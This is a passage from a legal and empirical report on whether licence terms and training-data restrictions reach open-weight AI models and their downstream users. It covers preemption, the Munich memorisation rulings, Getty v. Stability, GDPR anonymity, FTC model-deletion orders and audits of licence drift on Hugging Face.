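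A more recent decision from the same court favours enforcement. Reddit sued Anthropic for allegedly collecting its users' posts to train Claude. According to Crowell's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), Judge Trina Thompson ruled on 30 March 2026 that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims. She found that a ban on collecting data for commercial use created obligations beyond those of copyright. That reasoning could help a developer defend a non-commercial licence.

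The ruling is a limited guide to model licences. The federal court sent the case back to state court without deciding whether Anthropic had broken the contract. Crowell describes the ruling as applying the extra-element test, which does not resolve Alsup's question. Reddit also alleged that Anthropic had bypassed technical barriers and violated users' privacy. A developer that offers its weights for anyone to download could rarely allege anything similar.

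Henderson and Lemley wrote before the Reddit decision. They expected the outcome to depend on both the court and the kind of term:

| Term | Courts that follow *ProCD* | Second Circuit, after *Genius* | Courts that adopt Alsup's approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on building a competing model | May survive, though the harm to competition could persuade a court otherwise | Probably preempted | Probably preempted |
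| Ban on commercial use | Almost certainly survives the express test | Preempted if the banned use is copying uncopyrightable material | At risk |
| Safety ban | Likely to survive | Better chance the further it is from copying | May survive if it protects the public |

Bans on competition are the hardest terms to enforce. Llama 2's licence forbade people to use the model or its outputs to improve other language models, a restriction that Meta dropped in Llama 3.1. Henderson and Lemley see little difference between such terms and the claim that failed in *Genius*. They also object to the double standard of AI companies imposing these terms while defending their own training on other people's work as fair use. Antitrust law gives a court another reason to refuse enforcement. Suing for copyright infringement instead of breach of contract might not help, because a court can refuse to enforce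 a copyright whose owner uses it to suppress competition. An appeals court did so in *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990) because a software licence barred the customer from competing for 99 years.

Non-commercial terms have a better chance because a court may treat them as a demand for payment from business users, and promises to pay usually escape express preemption. This argument is weakened by the fact that a non-commercial term shuts out even businesses that would pay, whereas a developer that only wanted payment could set a price. In the *X Corp.* case, X's wish to charge for the data counted against it.

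Safety bans are less like copyright because they concern what people do to others. A ban on impersonation, for example, protects privacy, and Alsup said privacy laws should not be preempted. Henderson and Lemley think narrow safety terms should survive unless a company uses them to disguise a commercial restriction. Safety limits are therefore more likely than commercial ones to survive preemption, although the rules on copyright conditions and contract damages favour commercial limits.

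The *Vizio* lawsuit could affect who may bring such claims. The Software Freedom Conservancy, a free-software charity, sued the television maker Vizio under the GNU General Public License, though it hadn't written the software. It asked the court to enforce the licence as a contract by ordering Vizio to release its source code. Heather Meeker's blog post *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024) notes that Vizio had failed to move the case to federal court by arguing preemption, and suggests that Alsup's reasoning might give it another chance on appeal. If the charity's theory succeeds, parties other than the laboratory might be able to enforce a model's terms, but they would still have to show that the defendant had agreed to them.

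Copyright preemption is a product of American federalism. The SpicyIP post calls it irrelevant in India but argues that an Indian court might still refuse to enforce a term that takes away users' rights under copyright law.

### Other legal routes

Several other laws seem unlikely to solve these problems. The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, but anyone can open published weights, so there is no lock to bypass. A developer might argue that a model's trained refusals are a lock, but in 2024 the Copyright Office took the position that evading them, including by fine-tuning, is not a violation. A ban in a licence file is even less like a lock, because it is only a written instruction. Barry Sookman's blog (2025) reports a ruling that a company does not violate this part of the DMCA by ignoring a similar instruction, the robots.txt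 file that lists pages automated programs should leave alone.

Computer misuse law punishes people for entering computers without permission. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that someone with permission to use a system does not break the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. A person who downloads weights runs them on his own machine. Some scholars argue that removing a model's safeguards gives unauthorised access to hidden parts of it, but Henderson and Lemley find this argument strained, since the developer has already handed over the entire model. Courts continue to read the statute narrowly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) describes a decision of 4 August 2026 that lifted an order barring Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon. The court held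 that Perplexity's customers were the ones accessing Amazon's computers.

Trade secret law protects valuable information only while it remains secret, so a developer that publishes its weights gives up this protection. The law is more useful against theft of an unreleased model, though the developer's claim weakens as copies spread.

A separate EU database right protects people who invest substantially in collecting, checking or presenting data. Like copyright, it can be enforced against people who never agreed to a licence. The 2024 post on Kluwer Copyright Blog calls it a strong candidate for protecting weights, but they may not qualify. EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and a single weight means little without the others. The EU's highest court has also held that money spent creating data, rather than gathering existing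 data, does not count. An American company with no base in the EU could not claim the right.

Perhaps the closest court decision so far comes from China, though it did not concern a licence. Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, had used drawings it commissioned from artists to train a model that turns photographs of people into cartoon characters. A company called Yiruike later offered a similar effect in its own app. According to National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025), the Beijing Intellectual Property Court found the two models almost identical in structure and in some of their parameters, and Yiruike produced no evidence of substantial differences.

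On 31 March 2025 the court upheld a ruling against Yiruike for unfair competition. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) also records that the court did not find copyright infringement. An unfair competition claim needs neither copyright nor a contract, so it could reach a competitor who obtained the weights from someone else. But it depends on harm to the developer's business, which makes it a poor way to enforce safety limits. It might also fail in the United States, where courts have held that copyright law preempts similar claims.

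### The same fraud by three people

Suppose the university laboratory had gated Heron and made applicants click to accept its terms before downloading it. Three people then use the model to write fraudulent messages. Anna downloaded it from the laboratory. Ben bought Heron-Desk from the programmer, who had left out the laboratory's terms. Carl found a copy that an approved applicant had leaked to a file-sharing site.

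| Possible claim | Anna | Ben | Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Yes, unless preempted | No, but the laboratory can sue the programmer | No, but the laboratory can sue the person who leaked the file |
| Copyright, if weights qualify | Only if the fraud ban is a condition | Probably, if he had no valid licence | Yes, because he had no licence |
| Copyright, if weights do not qualify | No | No | No |
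| Trade secrets | No | Unlikely | Only if the weights were still secret and he had reason to know of the leak |
| Fraud laws | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If copyright protects the weights, Carl is the easiest to sue, because he had no permission to copy the model for any purpose, and the laboratory would not have to mention the fraud. Anna did have permission, so the laboratory would need to persuade a court that the ban on fraud was a condition of that permission. Ben's position depends on whether the programmer could pass on any rights after removing the terms. He might also argue that the laboratory's licence extends to everyone who receives the model, which would put him in Anna's position.

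Without copyright, the laboratory can sue only Anna, because the other two never agreed to a contract with it. Meta's takedown notices against copies of its leaked Llama model relied on copyright, and some recipients contested them.

Trade secret law is unlikely to help the laboratory where the licence does not. If the laboratory had approved hundreds of applicants without requiring confidentiality, it would struggle to show that Heron was secret even before the leak.

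If the three had sold customer-service software instead of committing fraud, the laboratory would have a clearer financial loss but would face the same obstacles to suing Ben and Carl under contract law. The last row of the table would no longer apply, because breaking a non-commercial term is not a crime. Public authorities and victims can act against the fraud without the laboratory's help, but only the laboratory is likely to pursue someone for selling its model.

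### Laws instead of licences

Henderson and Lemley conclude that legislatures and courts, not developers, should decide which uses of AI to forbid. A statute against fraud covers Anna, Ben and Carl equally. The public can also influence a statute, whereas a company writes its own terms and decides when to enforce them. Henderson and Lemley expect companies to defend their commercial interests long before suing over harm to strangers.

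Private terms can also discourage useful work. The Llama 3.2 policy forbids circumventing the model's safety measures, with no exception for researchers testing whether those measures work. This might lead a careful university to abandon such a study, though a criminal would ignore it. Making the terms unenforceable may not solve the problem, because earlier research cited by Newman and Sawicki found that void terms can still deter people. The RAIL Initiative relies partly on this deterrent effect to make its bans work.

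Some laws still rely on licences. California's AI Transparency Act requires covered developers to put a hidden marker in content their systems generate, and to require licensees to keep the system able to add it. A developer that learns of a violation has 96 hours to revoke the licence. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will achieve much for open-weight models if the licences have no force. The Act also orders licensees to stop using the system after revocation, which gives the term more support than a purely private one has. But that order is of little help when the developer cannot identify who has the model.

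Other policymakers have moved safety requirements out of the licence. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), an assessment of standards for openly shared technology, explains that harm was assessed under separate criteria partly because use restrictions are hard to enforce on later users.

Henderson and Lemley concede that their approach has drawbacks. If model terms are unenforceable, developers have fewer ways to stop misuse. They also regret that licences requiring people to share their improvements would lose their force. The First Amendment prevents US governments from banning some hate speech and disinformation that a private contract could forbid. How much this matters depends on what the licence forbids. The laboratory would lose little if a court struck out Heron's fraud clause, because fraud is already a crime, but it might have no statute to rely on if it wanted to keep Heron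 from writing lawful but hateful propaganda.

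## Whether restrictions on training data follow into the model

A dataset owner who forbids commercial use usually wants that limit to cover models trained on the data too. The owner could try a copyright claim against people who download such a model, if the weights contain copies of the data. The owner could also sue the developer for breach of contract, but that claim doesn't extend to people who download the model. If the data describe living people, data protection law may limit what others do with the model, whatever the licence says.

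### Copyright: the Munich rulings

A developer's copyright in its own weights is doubtful, but songwriters and photographers plainly have copyright in their works. If a model's weights contain copies of those works, anyone who copies the weights also copies the works and needs permission.

GEMA, which collects licence fees for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI in the Munich Regional Court over nine song lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models learn general patterns and do not store particular texts. On 11 November 2025 the court ruled mostly for GEMA. The Decoder reports that the judges compared the lyrics with ChatGPT's output and found the songs too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. They concluded that the models had memorised the lyrics, and that the presence of the words in the weights, even if only as probabilities, counted as copying.

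The court granted an injunction, damages and disclosure of information. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the court dismissed a separate claim that OpenAI had violated the writers' personal rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. The case is now before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

GEMA then won a second case in the same court, against the American company Suno, whose software generates songs on request. The judgment of 31 July 2026 (LG München I, 2026) concerns six works, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the refrain of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings, and had bypassed a technical barrier on YouTube to obtain these songs.

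To show that Suno's model contained the songs, GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, the title and a broad style such as "Latino Pop". They gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm, yet Suno returned recognisable versions of the original tunes. The same words can fit many melodies, so the court concluded that the tunes had come from the model.

Suno objected that GEMA had provoked these results with thousands of elaborate prompts. The court found that only 338 of GEMA's 3,779 prompts concerned the six songs, and that repeating an identical prompt does not steer a model towards a particular answer. GEMA had entered the prompt for one song 176 times and submitted the output that showed the infringement most clearly. This evidence is a poor measure of how often an ordinary user would hear the song, but the court had to decide only whether the song was in the model.

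Suno also argued that its model was far too small to hold its training data. The judges answered that GEMA only had to prove that the model had memorised six songs. It also did not matter that no single parameter contained a tune. An MP3 file discards much of a recording, and some image files scatter a picture's information throughout the file, but both are still copies.

LG München I added that a copy can exist even if recovering the work takes special knowledge, such as full access to the parameters. This matters for open-weight models, because everyone who downloads one has that access. A developer could add a filter that stops its own chatbot from reciting a song, but under this reasoning the weights would still contain a copy of the song.

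European law allows people to copy works for text and data mining (automated analysis that looks for patterns) unless the owner has reserved its rights. The court accepted that this exception applies to AI training, but only to copies made while preparing the training data, because copies that remain in the finished model serve no further analysis. The judges wrote that if developers have no technical means of preventing memorisation, the exception does not permit training on protected works.

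The court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in its models on German servers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also barred Suno from making the songs available to the German public by offering a model that contains them. This second order resembles a ban on publishing the weights. The judgment is not yet final, according to the law firm CMS.

### Copyright: the London ruling and the EU's highest court

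Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, an open-weight model. By the trial Getty had accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and it dropped its claims about training and outputs, as Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* explains. That left a claim of secondary infringement, which covers importing or dealing in an article that one knows, or has reason to believe, is an infringing copy. The court had to decide whether a model could be such a copy.

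On 4 November 2025, a week before the first Munich ruling, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's claim. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) summarises her finding that, on the evidence, Stable Diffusion's weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs. A model that was trained on a photograph but does not store it is therefore not an infringing copy.

The Decoder concludes that UK law does not recognise weights as infringing copies. That goes further than the London ruling, in which the judge found that nothing had been stored. The Munich judges had outputs that closely matched particular songs and found that the models had memorised them. An English court with evidence of a memorised photograph might still treat the weights as a copy. The legal disagreement is about how to classify information from which a computer can rebuild a work.

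Chambers' *Copyright and AI remain in focus for 2026* reports that the judge gave Getty permission to appeal because she found the appeal had "a real prospect of success". Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* (2026) reports that Getty was taking the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. The outcome will affect where developers train, because if weights are not copies, a company can train a model in a country with permissive rules and distribute it in the UK without infringing the rights of the people whose work it used.

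The Court of Justice of the European Union could settle the matter for EU member states, but its first case on generative AI may not. In that case, the Hungarian publisher Like Company accuses Google of using its news articles to train Gemini and to answer users' questions. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich court, in its OpenAI judgment, pointed to this case as one that would clarify the law.

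On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised the Court of Justice of the European Union not to answer the questions about training. His advice is independent and does not bind the Court. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), he still discusses training in case the Court wants guidance. He thinks it involves copying protected works, but warns that some of his views on these hypothetical questions are provisional. If the Court follows his advice, the German appeal courts will have to decide the Munich cases without its answer.

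### What memorisation would mean for a released model

Suppose the university laboratory trained Heron on 10,000 short stories that a publisher had licensed for research only, and that Heron can reproduce two of them. The hosting company copies the weights onto a server in Germany. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the company has copied two stories without permission, even though it never dealt with the publisher. Quantizing the model would probably not help, because a less precise copy is still a copy if the stories remain recognisable.

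The other 9,998 stories also helped to train Heron, but they give the publisher no claim over the weights. Copyright therefore extends a dataset's restrictions to a model only for the items the model memorised. The LG München I judgment cites research suggesting that memorisation happens mainly in large models and with items that appear repeatedly in the training data. A small model that sorts customer complaints may retain nothing recognisable.

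Many dataset owners could not bring such a claim, because they collected other people's texts and own no copyright in them. An owner who holds the copyright could use it to enforce either a commercial or a safety limit. The claim would not depend on what the hosting company did with Heron, since any copy of the two stories made without permission would infringe. In practice, licence sellers such as GEMA have the money and motive to sue, so these claims are likely to enforce commercial limits first.

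### Contract: Fastcase v. Alexi

Anyone can freely copy court opinions in the United States, so a company that sells a database of them has to rely on other protection. Fastcase had spent decades organising such a database. In December 2021 it agreed to supply the data, with daily updates, to a Canadian company now called Alexi. At the time, Alexi prepared legal memos for clients, using a search system to find relevant passages and human lawyers to review the results.

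Fastcase's data agreement with Alexi defined the permitted purpose as "internal research purposes". It barred any use of the data "for commercial purposes" or to compete with Fastcase, as Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) reports. It also barred Alexi from selling, publishing or distributing the data. But the agreement's introduction described the data as supplied "for Alexsei's legal memos" (Alexsei was Alexi's earlier name), according to LawNext's *Fastcase and Alexi Head to Court This Week in High-Stakes Fight* (2026).

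Alexi later launched a legal research product built on generative AI. Fastcase sent a notice of breach in October 2025, ended the agreement and sued in federal court in Washington on 26 November. Fastcase argues that Alexi used the data to train and run a competing commercial product, and that showing users the full text of cases amounts to publishing them. LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) reports Fastcase's claim that Alexi's lawyers admitted the company used the material as "training data" and said it would continue to do so.

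Alexi replies that the agreement was never meant to keep the data out of its generative AI product. It argues that the data were meant for producing research memos with an AI model, and that the two companies' dealings over the years support this reading. The agreement's reference to memos helps Alexi because it was already selling memos when it signed. If "commercial purposes" covered everything that earned Alexi money, the agreement would have forbidden the use it was written to allow. Fastcase can answer that consulting a database to write a memo is research, but building a rival database product is not. The parties signed a year before ChatGPT appeared, and the quoted terms do not mention training.

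Alexi asked the court to restore its access to the data while the case continued. The court refused on 18 December 2025 because it found the alleged harm too speculative. In June 2026 Fastcase (2026) asked for judgment without a trial on its contract claim. According to MLex's *Alexi says it never violated licensing agreement with Fastcase* (2026), Alexi responded that Fastcase could not identify a single provision Alexi had violated. When the parties went to court in July 2026, no judge had decided whether training a commercial model can count as internal research.

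Even if Fastcase won completely, other dataset owners would learn little about how the law treats released weights. Proskauer notes that Fastcase made no copyright claim, because copyright does not protect the material. Fastcase relied instead on its contract with Alexi and on trade secret law, which may protect the way it organised the cases. If Alexi had published its weights, a law firm that downloaded them would have had no contract with Fastcase, and Fastcase would find it difficult to bring a trade secret claim against the firm unless the firm knew that Alexi had misused the data.

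Fastcase could put pressure on Alexi by cutting off its supply of new judgments, which a legal research product needs every day. Most dataset owners lack this advantage. The owner of a fixed dataset, such as a collection of photographs, has nothing to withhold once the developer has a copy.

### Data protection and anonymous models

Under the purpose limitation rule in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must collect personal data for specified purposes and may not later use them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes. To judge compatibility, it has to consider how closely the purposes are related, what people would expect from the context in which they gave their data, how sensitive the data are, how the new use could affect those people, and what safeguards exist. People can consent to a new purpose, and the law treats further use for scientific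 research as compatible if suitable safeguards are in place.

Unlike a licence, the GDPR's purpose limitation rule binds every organisation that handles the data, including those that received it secondhand. But the GDPR covers only information about identifiable people. If a model trained on medical records reveals nothing about any particular patient, its weights may count as anonymous. The rule would then not apply to the weights, even though it applied to every training record.

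Regulators have disagreed about when a model trained on personal data is itself subject to data protection law. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models do not store personal data, so the GDPR does not apply to merely keeping one. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, took a stricter view that December in its Opinion 28/2024, advising authorities to decide case by case. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if both the likelihood of extracting that data directly from the model and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even accidentally, are insignificant. The assessment must cover every method that the developer or anyone else could reasonably be expected to use.

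The GDPR test for whether a model is anonymous is harder to pass after its weights are made public. A hospital can control which employees query a model kept on its own computers, but if it publishes the weights, it has to allow for attacks by unknown people with unlimited time. A model that was anonymous inside the hospital might therefore not be anonymous on Hugging Face. In that case, everyone who uses it for more than purely personal purposes may have duties under the GDPR.

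The Board also considered models built from unlawfully collected data. If such a model still contains personal data, a company that adopts it should appropriately check how the developer obtained that data, because the developer's breach may make the company's own use unlawful. If the developer anonymizes the model before anyone puts it to use, the breach does not affect later use. A restriction on personal data can therefore disappear during training even when the developer broke it. The Board expressly did not address when a new purpose is compatible with the original one, so its opinion does not settle how far purpose limitation extends for models that still contain personal data.

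### Attaching a purpose to the model

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025), the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier propose a rule under which whoever trains a model must define its purpose, and nobody may use the model for anything else. The rule would apply to the model itself, whether or not its weights contained personal data.

One of their examples is a model that detects depression. Patients agree to let medical researchers use their data because they hope to improve treatment. The model estimates whether a new person has depression and may reveal nothing about the patients whose data trained it. Somebody then passes it to a company that screens job applicants. The patients' privacy is intact, but their data have helped to create a tool that could keep people like them out of work. They cannot object under the GDPR, because the anonymous model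 does not count as their personal data.

Existing law gives the applicants some protection. The company handles their personal data when it runs the model on them, and an estimate of someone's mental health is sensitive information that an employer can rarely justify collecting. Consent would be a weak justification, because applicants who want the job are hardly free to refuse. The EU's AI Act also classifies recruitment software as high-risk, and a company that makes an ordinary AI system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on a provider's legal duties.

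These rules make the proposal less necessary in this example, but not redundant. They apply mainly once someone prepares to use the model on applicants, who may never learn that it assessed them. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's rule would have barred the researchers from handing over the model for recruitment, and a regulator could have acted before the company screened anyone. The same rule could stop a company from turning a research model into a product, so it could enforce commercial limits as well as safety limits, but its main justification is preventing harm to the people a model assesses.

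Enforcing the rule would be harder than writing it, because an authority would have to discover that a company was running the depression detector. It could inspect an employer in Germany or demand records from a supplier of recruitment software, but it could do much less about a copy on a private computer or a company outside the EU. A fine-tuned or distilled version might also show no sign of the original purpose, and the law would have to specify whether the restriction still applied.

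General-purpose models are also difficult to restrict by purpose. The depression detector has one obvious use, whereas a language model can summarise a contract, write a poem and assess an applicant's mood. If its developer declares the purpose to be "processing text", the restriction excludes almost nothing. A short list of approved tasks would exclude most of the uses that make the model valuable, including harmless ones nobody had thought of. Lawmakers could ban particular uses instead, as RAILs do, but that would abandon the central idea of tying the model to the purpose it was built for. The proposal is therefore much more convincing for specialised models, especially those trained on medical data, than for the most downloaded models.

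### Orders to delete a model

A regulator that finds a breach can order a company to destroy the model as well as the data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, did this in its 2019 order against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data by deception and was already insolvent by the time of the order. The order covered any algorithms that originated even partly from the data.

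In the Everalbum case, announced in January 2021, the FTC applied the same remedy to modern AI. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. According to the FTC, it told users that it would not apply face recognition unless they turned the feature on, but the feature was on by default for most users, who could not turn it off. The company combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. It also kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts.

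Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photographs, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and every model or algorithm it had developed even partly with users' photographs. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the company had to give up the fruits of its deception. If the settlement had not covered models and algorithms, Everalbum could have deleted the photographs and kept selling what it had developed with them.

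In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo. Their weight-loss app was aimed at children as young as eight and, according to the FTC, collected their information without proper consent from their parents. The companies paid $1.5 million, deleted the data and had to destroy any algorithms derived from them. Later settlements applied the remedy to other businesses:

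| Company and year | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete besides the data |
|---|---|---|
| Edmodo, 2023 | The education company collected children's data without valid consent | Models and algorithms developed with the data |
| Ring, 2023 | The maker of home cameras let staff view private videos and used videos to train algorithms without consent | Models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed |
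| Rite Aid, 2023 | The pharmacy chain's face recognition system wrongly marked customers as likely shoplifters | Algorithms and other products developed with the images, including those held by third parties, which it had to tell to delete them |
| Avast, 2024 | The security software company sold users' browsing data after promising to protect their privacy | Products and algorithms that its subsidiary had derived from the data |

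These companies settled, so no court had to decide whether the FTC could have forced them to destroy their models. Most were specialised models that the companies kept on their own systems or supplied to business customers. An order covering any model developed "in part" with tainted data has much larger consequences for a general-purpose model, where one unlawful source may account for a tiny fraction of the training text. European authorities can also order a developer to erase a model, but the Board's opinion requires them to keep such measures proportionate and to consider milder ones.

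### A deletion order after release

Suppose a company built Heron from private messages it obtained by deceiving its users, and published the weights before the FTC issued an order against it. The company could delete its own files and take Heron off Hugging Face. The programmer's Heron-Desk might well meet the order's definition of a model developed partly with the messages, but the order would be addressed to the company, and she is neither its employee nor its agent. Nor is the hosting company or the fraudster who keeps a copy at home.

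A requirement like Rite Aid's to tell third parties to delete what they hold would help only if the company knew who they were. The company could write to every approved applicant after a gated release, but would have only a download count after an open one. Some recipients would probably comply with a public request, particularly businesses that feared becoming the next target. The FTC would need a separate case against anyone who refused, and would have to show that the person had broken the law. Downloading a published model is not in itself deceptive.

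Under the GDPR, a European authority has more options if Heron still contains personal data. A hosting company in the EU is responsible for its own processing, so the authority could order it to delete its copy without treating it as a participant in the developer's wrongdoing. When someone is entitled to have data erased, an organisation that made the data public must also take reasonable steps to inform others using it. Similarly, where the Munich rulings apply, copyright law lets an author sue each business that stores a memorised work in Germany. Both approaches still require finding each holder individually.

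A deletion order is therefore most useful against a company that wants to profit openly from its own model. It can take away an advantage the company gained by breaking a commercial or privacy restriction, and the prospect of losing an expensive model may deter others from using tainted data. It does much less to prevent harm from weights that are already public.

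## How often restrictions disappear as models are passed on

Researchers measure licence drift, the loss or replacement of licence terms as data and models pass downstream, by comparing the licence label on a work with the labels on what was built from it. If a model carries the permissive MIT licence but its training data were labelled non-commercial, the label has drifted. Most audits cover Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub. Across these audits, labels with commercial limits or use bans rarely reach the final application, but estimates of how many label changes break a licence vary widely.

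### From dataset to application

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected the public records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face, up to 22 April 2025. They linked a model to its training data if the model's record named the dataset.

To find applications, the researchers took the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched GitHub for Python files containing the models' names. A name might appear only in a comment, so they analysed each file's structure and used a list of 11,000 typical commands to keep only the files whose code called the model. This left 136,375 repositories (project folders) that used 6,999 models. They then used a program called ScanCode to identify the licences in each repository's licence and notice files.

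The researchers grouped hundreds of licences into categories and calculated how often a work stayed in the same category as the one it was built on. A follow-up, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. The last column of the table covers the 87,639 chains in which all three had a recognised licence.

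| Licence category | Kept from dataset to model (2025) | Kept from model to application (2025) | Kept from dataset to application (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 82.8% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| Non-commercial | 20.7% | 6.7% | Under 7%, grouped with licences that forbid altered versions |
| Share-alike (derivatives must keep the same terms) | 3.9% | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| AI-specific, such as RAILs and Llama licences | Not reported | 0.4% | Under 7% |

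As a rough estimate from the 2025 rates, 207 of 1,000 links from non-commercial datasets to models would keep the non-commercial term. If each of those 207 models were then used in one application, the 6.7% rate would leave about 14 applications with the term. This assumes that models trained on non-commercial data lose the term as often as other non-commercial models, which the 2025 audit did not test.

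The 2026 figure is better because it comes from whole chains. It implies that fewer than 70 in 1,000 keep the non-commercial term, though some of those are coincidences. An application's author may choose a non-commercial licence after the model's developer has dropped the dataset's terms.

Commercial limits on data often disappear as soon as someone trains a model. The dataset wukong100m forbids commercial use and altered versions, but Jewitt and colleagues found that none of the 89 models trained on it had a licence of that type. AI-specific licences lasted longer in the 2026 audit. They were kept in 55.8% of steps from dataset to model, but in only 4.2% of steps from model to application. For example, StarCoder's RAIL was missing from 314 of the 321 labelled applications that used the model.

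The 4.2% rate is about ten times the 0.4% in the earlier audit, but the samples differ. The 2025 rate covers popular models whether or not their makers named the training data, while the 2026 audit included only chains with a named dataset. In both samples, nearly all the AI-specific labels disappeared at this step.

In the 2026 audit, 62.3% of chains included at least one dataset, model or application with no recognisable licence, so that step had no label to lose. ImageNet-1K, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, had no licence on Hugging Face, but 208 of the 243 models trained on it had one. Someone who read only a model's licence label would not know that the terms for its training data were unclear.

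### How many changes break a licence

Jewitt and colleagues also estimated how many of the links they found in 2025 violated a licence. They built a table of licence compatibility rules, applied it to 362,424 links between models and applications, and flagged 128,568 of them (35.5%). The rate was 17.5% for links between datasets and models.

Most of the 35.5% comes from a single rule. In 84.9% of the flagged cases, a model had an AI-specific licence and the application had a permissive one. Without those cases, the violation rate would be about 5%. When the researchers applied two existing compatibility tables to the same type of link, they got rates of 1.1% and 3.2%. They argue that the older tables miss violations because they were designed for ordinary software, without use bans in mind. That is a fair criticism, but they also found that AI-specific licences commonly allow an application's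 own code to have a different licence if the developer includes the model's terms. A permissive label on the application is therefore weak evidence of a violation.

A stricter rule for counting conflicts gives a higher rate. In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 68,778 chains involving 12,180 GitHub repositories and found conflicts in 52%. They counted a conflict whenever a downstream licence was more permissive than the upstream licence on any of 23 points, such as patents or credit. Even MIT and Apache 2.0, two permissive licences that developers routinely combine, conflict under this rule. Between applications and models, the most common conflict was an application with no licence using a model under Apache 2.0. Pairs involving non-commercial or AI-specific licences were much rarer.

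Estimates of the violation rate run from about 1% to 52%, depending mostly on the rules for what counts as a violation. The retention rates are more useful for judging whether restrictions reach later users, because they require fewer legal assumptions.

### From one model to the next

An application usually runs a model unchanged, whereas a derivative model is more likely to fall under a flow-down clause. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used records of 1.86 million Hugging Face models to build family trees linking fine-tuned models to their parents. They compared licences across 320,065 parent–child links and found that the licence changed in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000.

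Apache 2.0 and MIT, which don't restrict use, account for more than 60% of the licences reported on the site. Many of the unchanged licences therefore had no use restriction in the first place, so it doesn't follow that 85% of restrictions survive fine-tuning.

Laufer and colleagues checked which way models more often moved between each pair of common licences, then looked for a single ordering that fit as many changes as possible. In the best ordering, 84.26% of changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. The first eight licences all restrict use, and include Gemma's, several Llama licences, two RAILs and a non-commercial Creative Commons licence. Permissive licences and those that require sharing on the same terms mostly come later. There are exceptions, such as Llama 3.3's licence, which comes after MIT.

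Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model or a derivative to give the recipient a copy of the agreement, which restricts uses such as generating pornography. Yet when a child model's licence differed from its parent's, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which contains such a restriction. Some models also moved from a non-commercial licence to MIT, which explicitly permits sale.

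Another study suggests that derivative models keep limits on commercial use more often than applications do. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, examined lines of descent among language models. Of the lines with declared licences, 1.85% kept the non-commercial licence CC-BY-NC-4.0 throughout, while 0.31% began with it and switched to Apache 2.0. Keeping the licence was about six times as common as switching to Apache 2.0, though some models switched to other licences.

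They found that 34.8% of licence patterns contained an incompatible step. Each pattern counts once, whether it occurs in one model family or thousands, so this is not the share of models with a conflict. Changes from non-commercial to commercial licences were the most common problem, making up 44.7% of the reasons for incompatibility. Changes from Llama, Gemma and similar licences to ordinary ones made up 19.3%, and losses of RAIL terms made up 5.3%. These shares partly reflect how many different licences exist in each group.

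Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal enforcement. Carelessness could produce the same pattern. The researchers found that a parent model's card was on average about twice as long as its derivative's, and that about 30% of derivatives' cards contained wording typical of automatically generated text. If software writes the new card, a restriction explained only in the old one can easily disappear without anyone deciding to remove it.

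### Missing licence texts and notices

Permissive licences are a useful comparison because they allow any use and require little more than including the licence text and copyright notice when passing on the work. If people often omit even these, they may not be dropping stricter terms deliberately.

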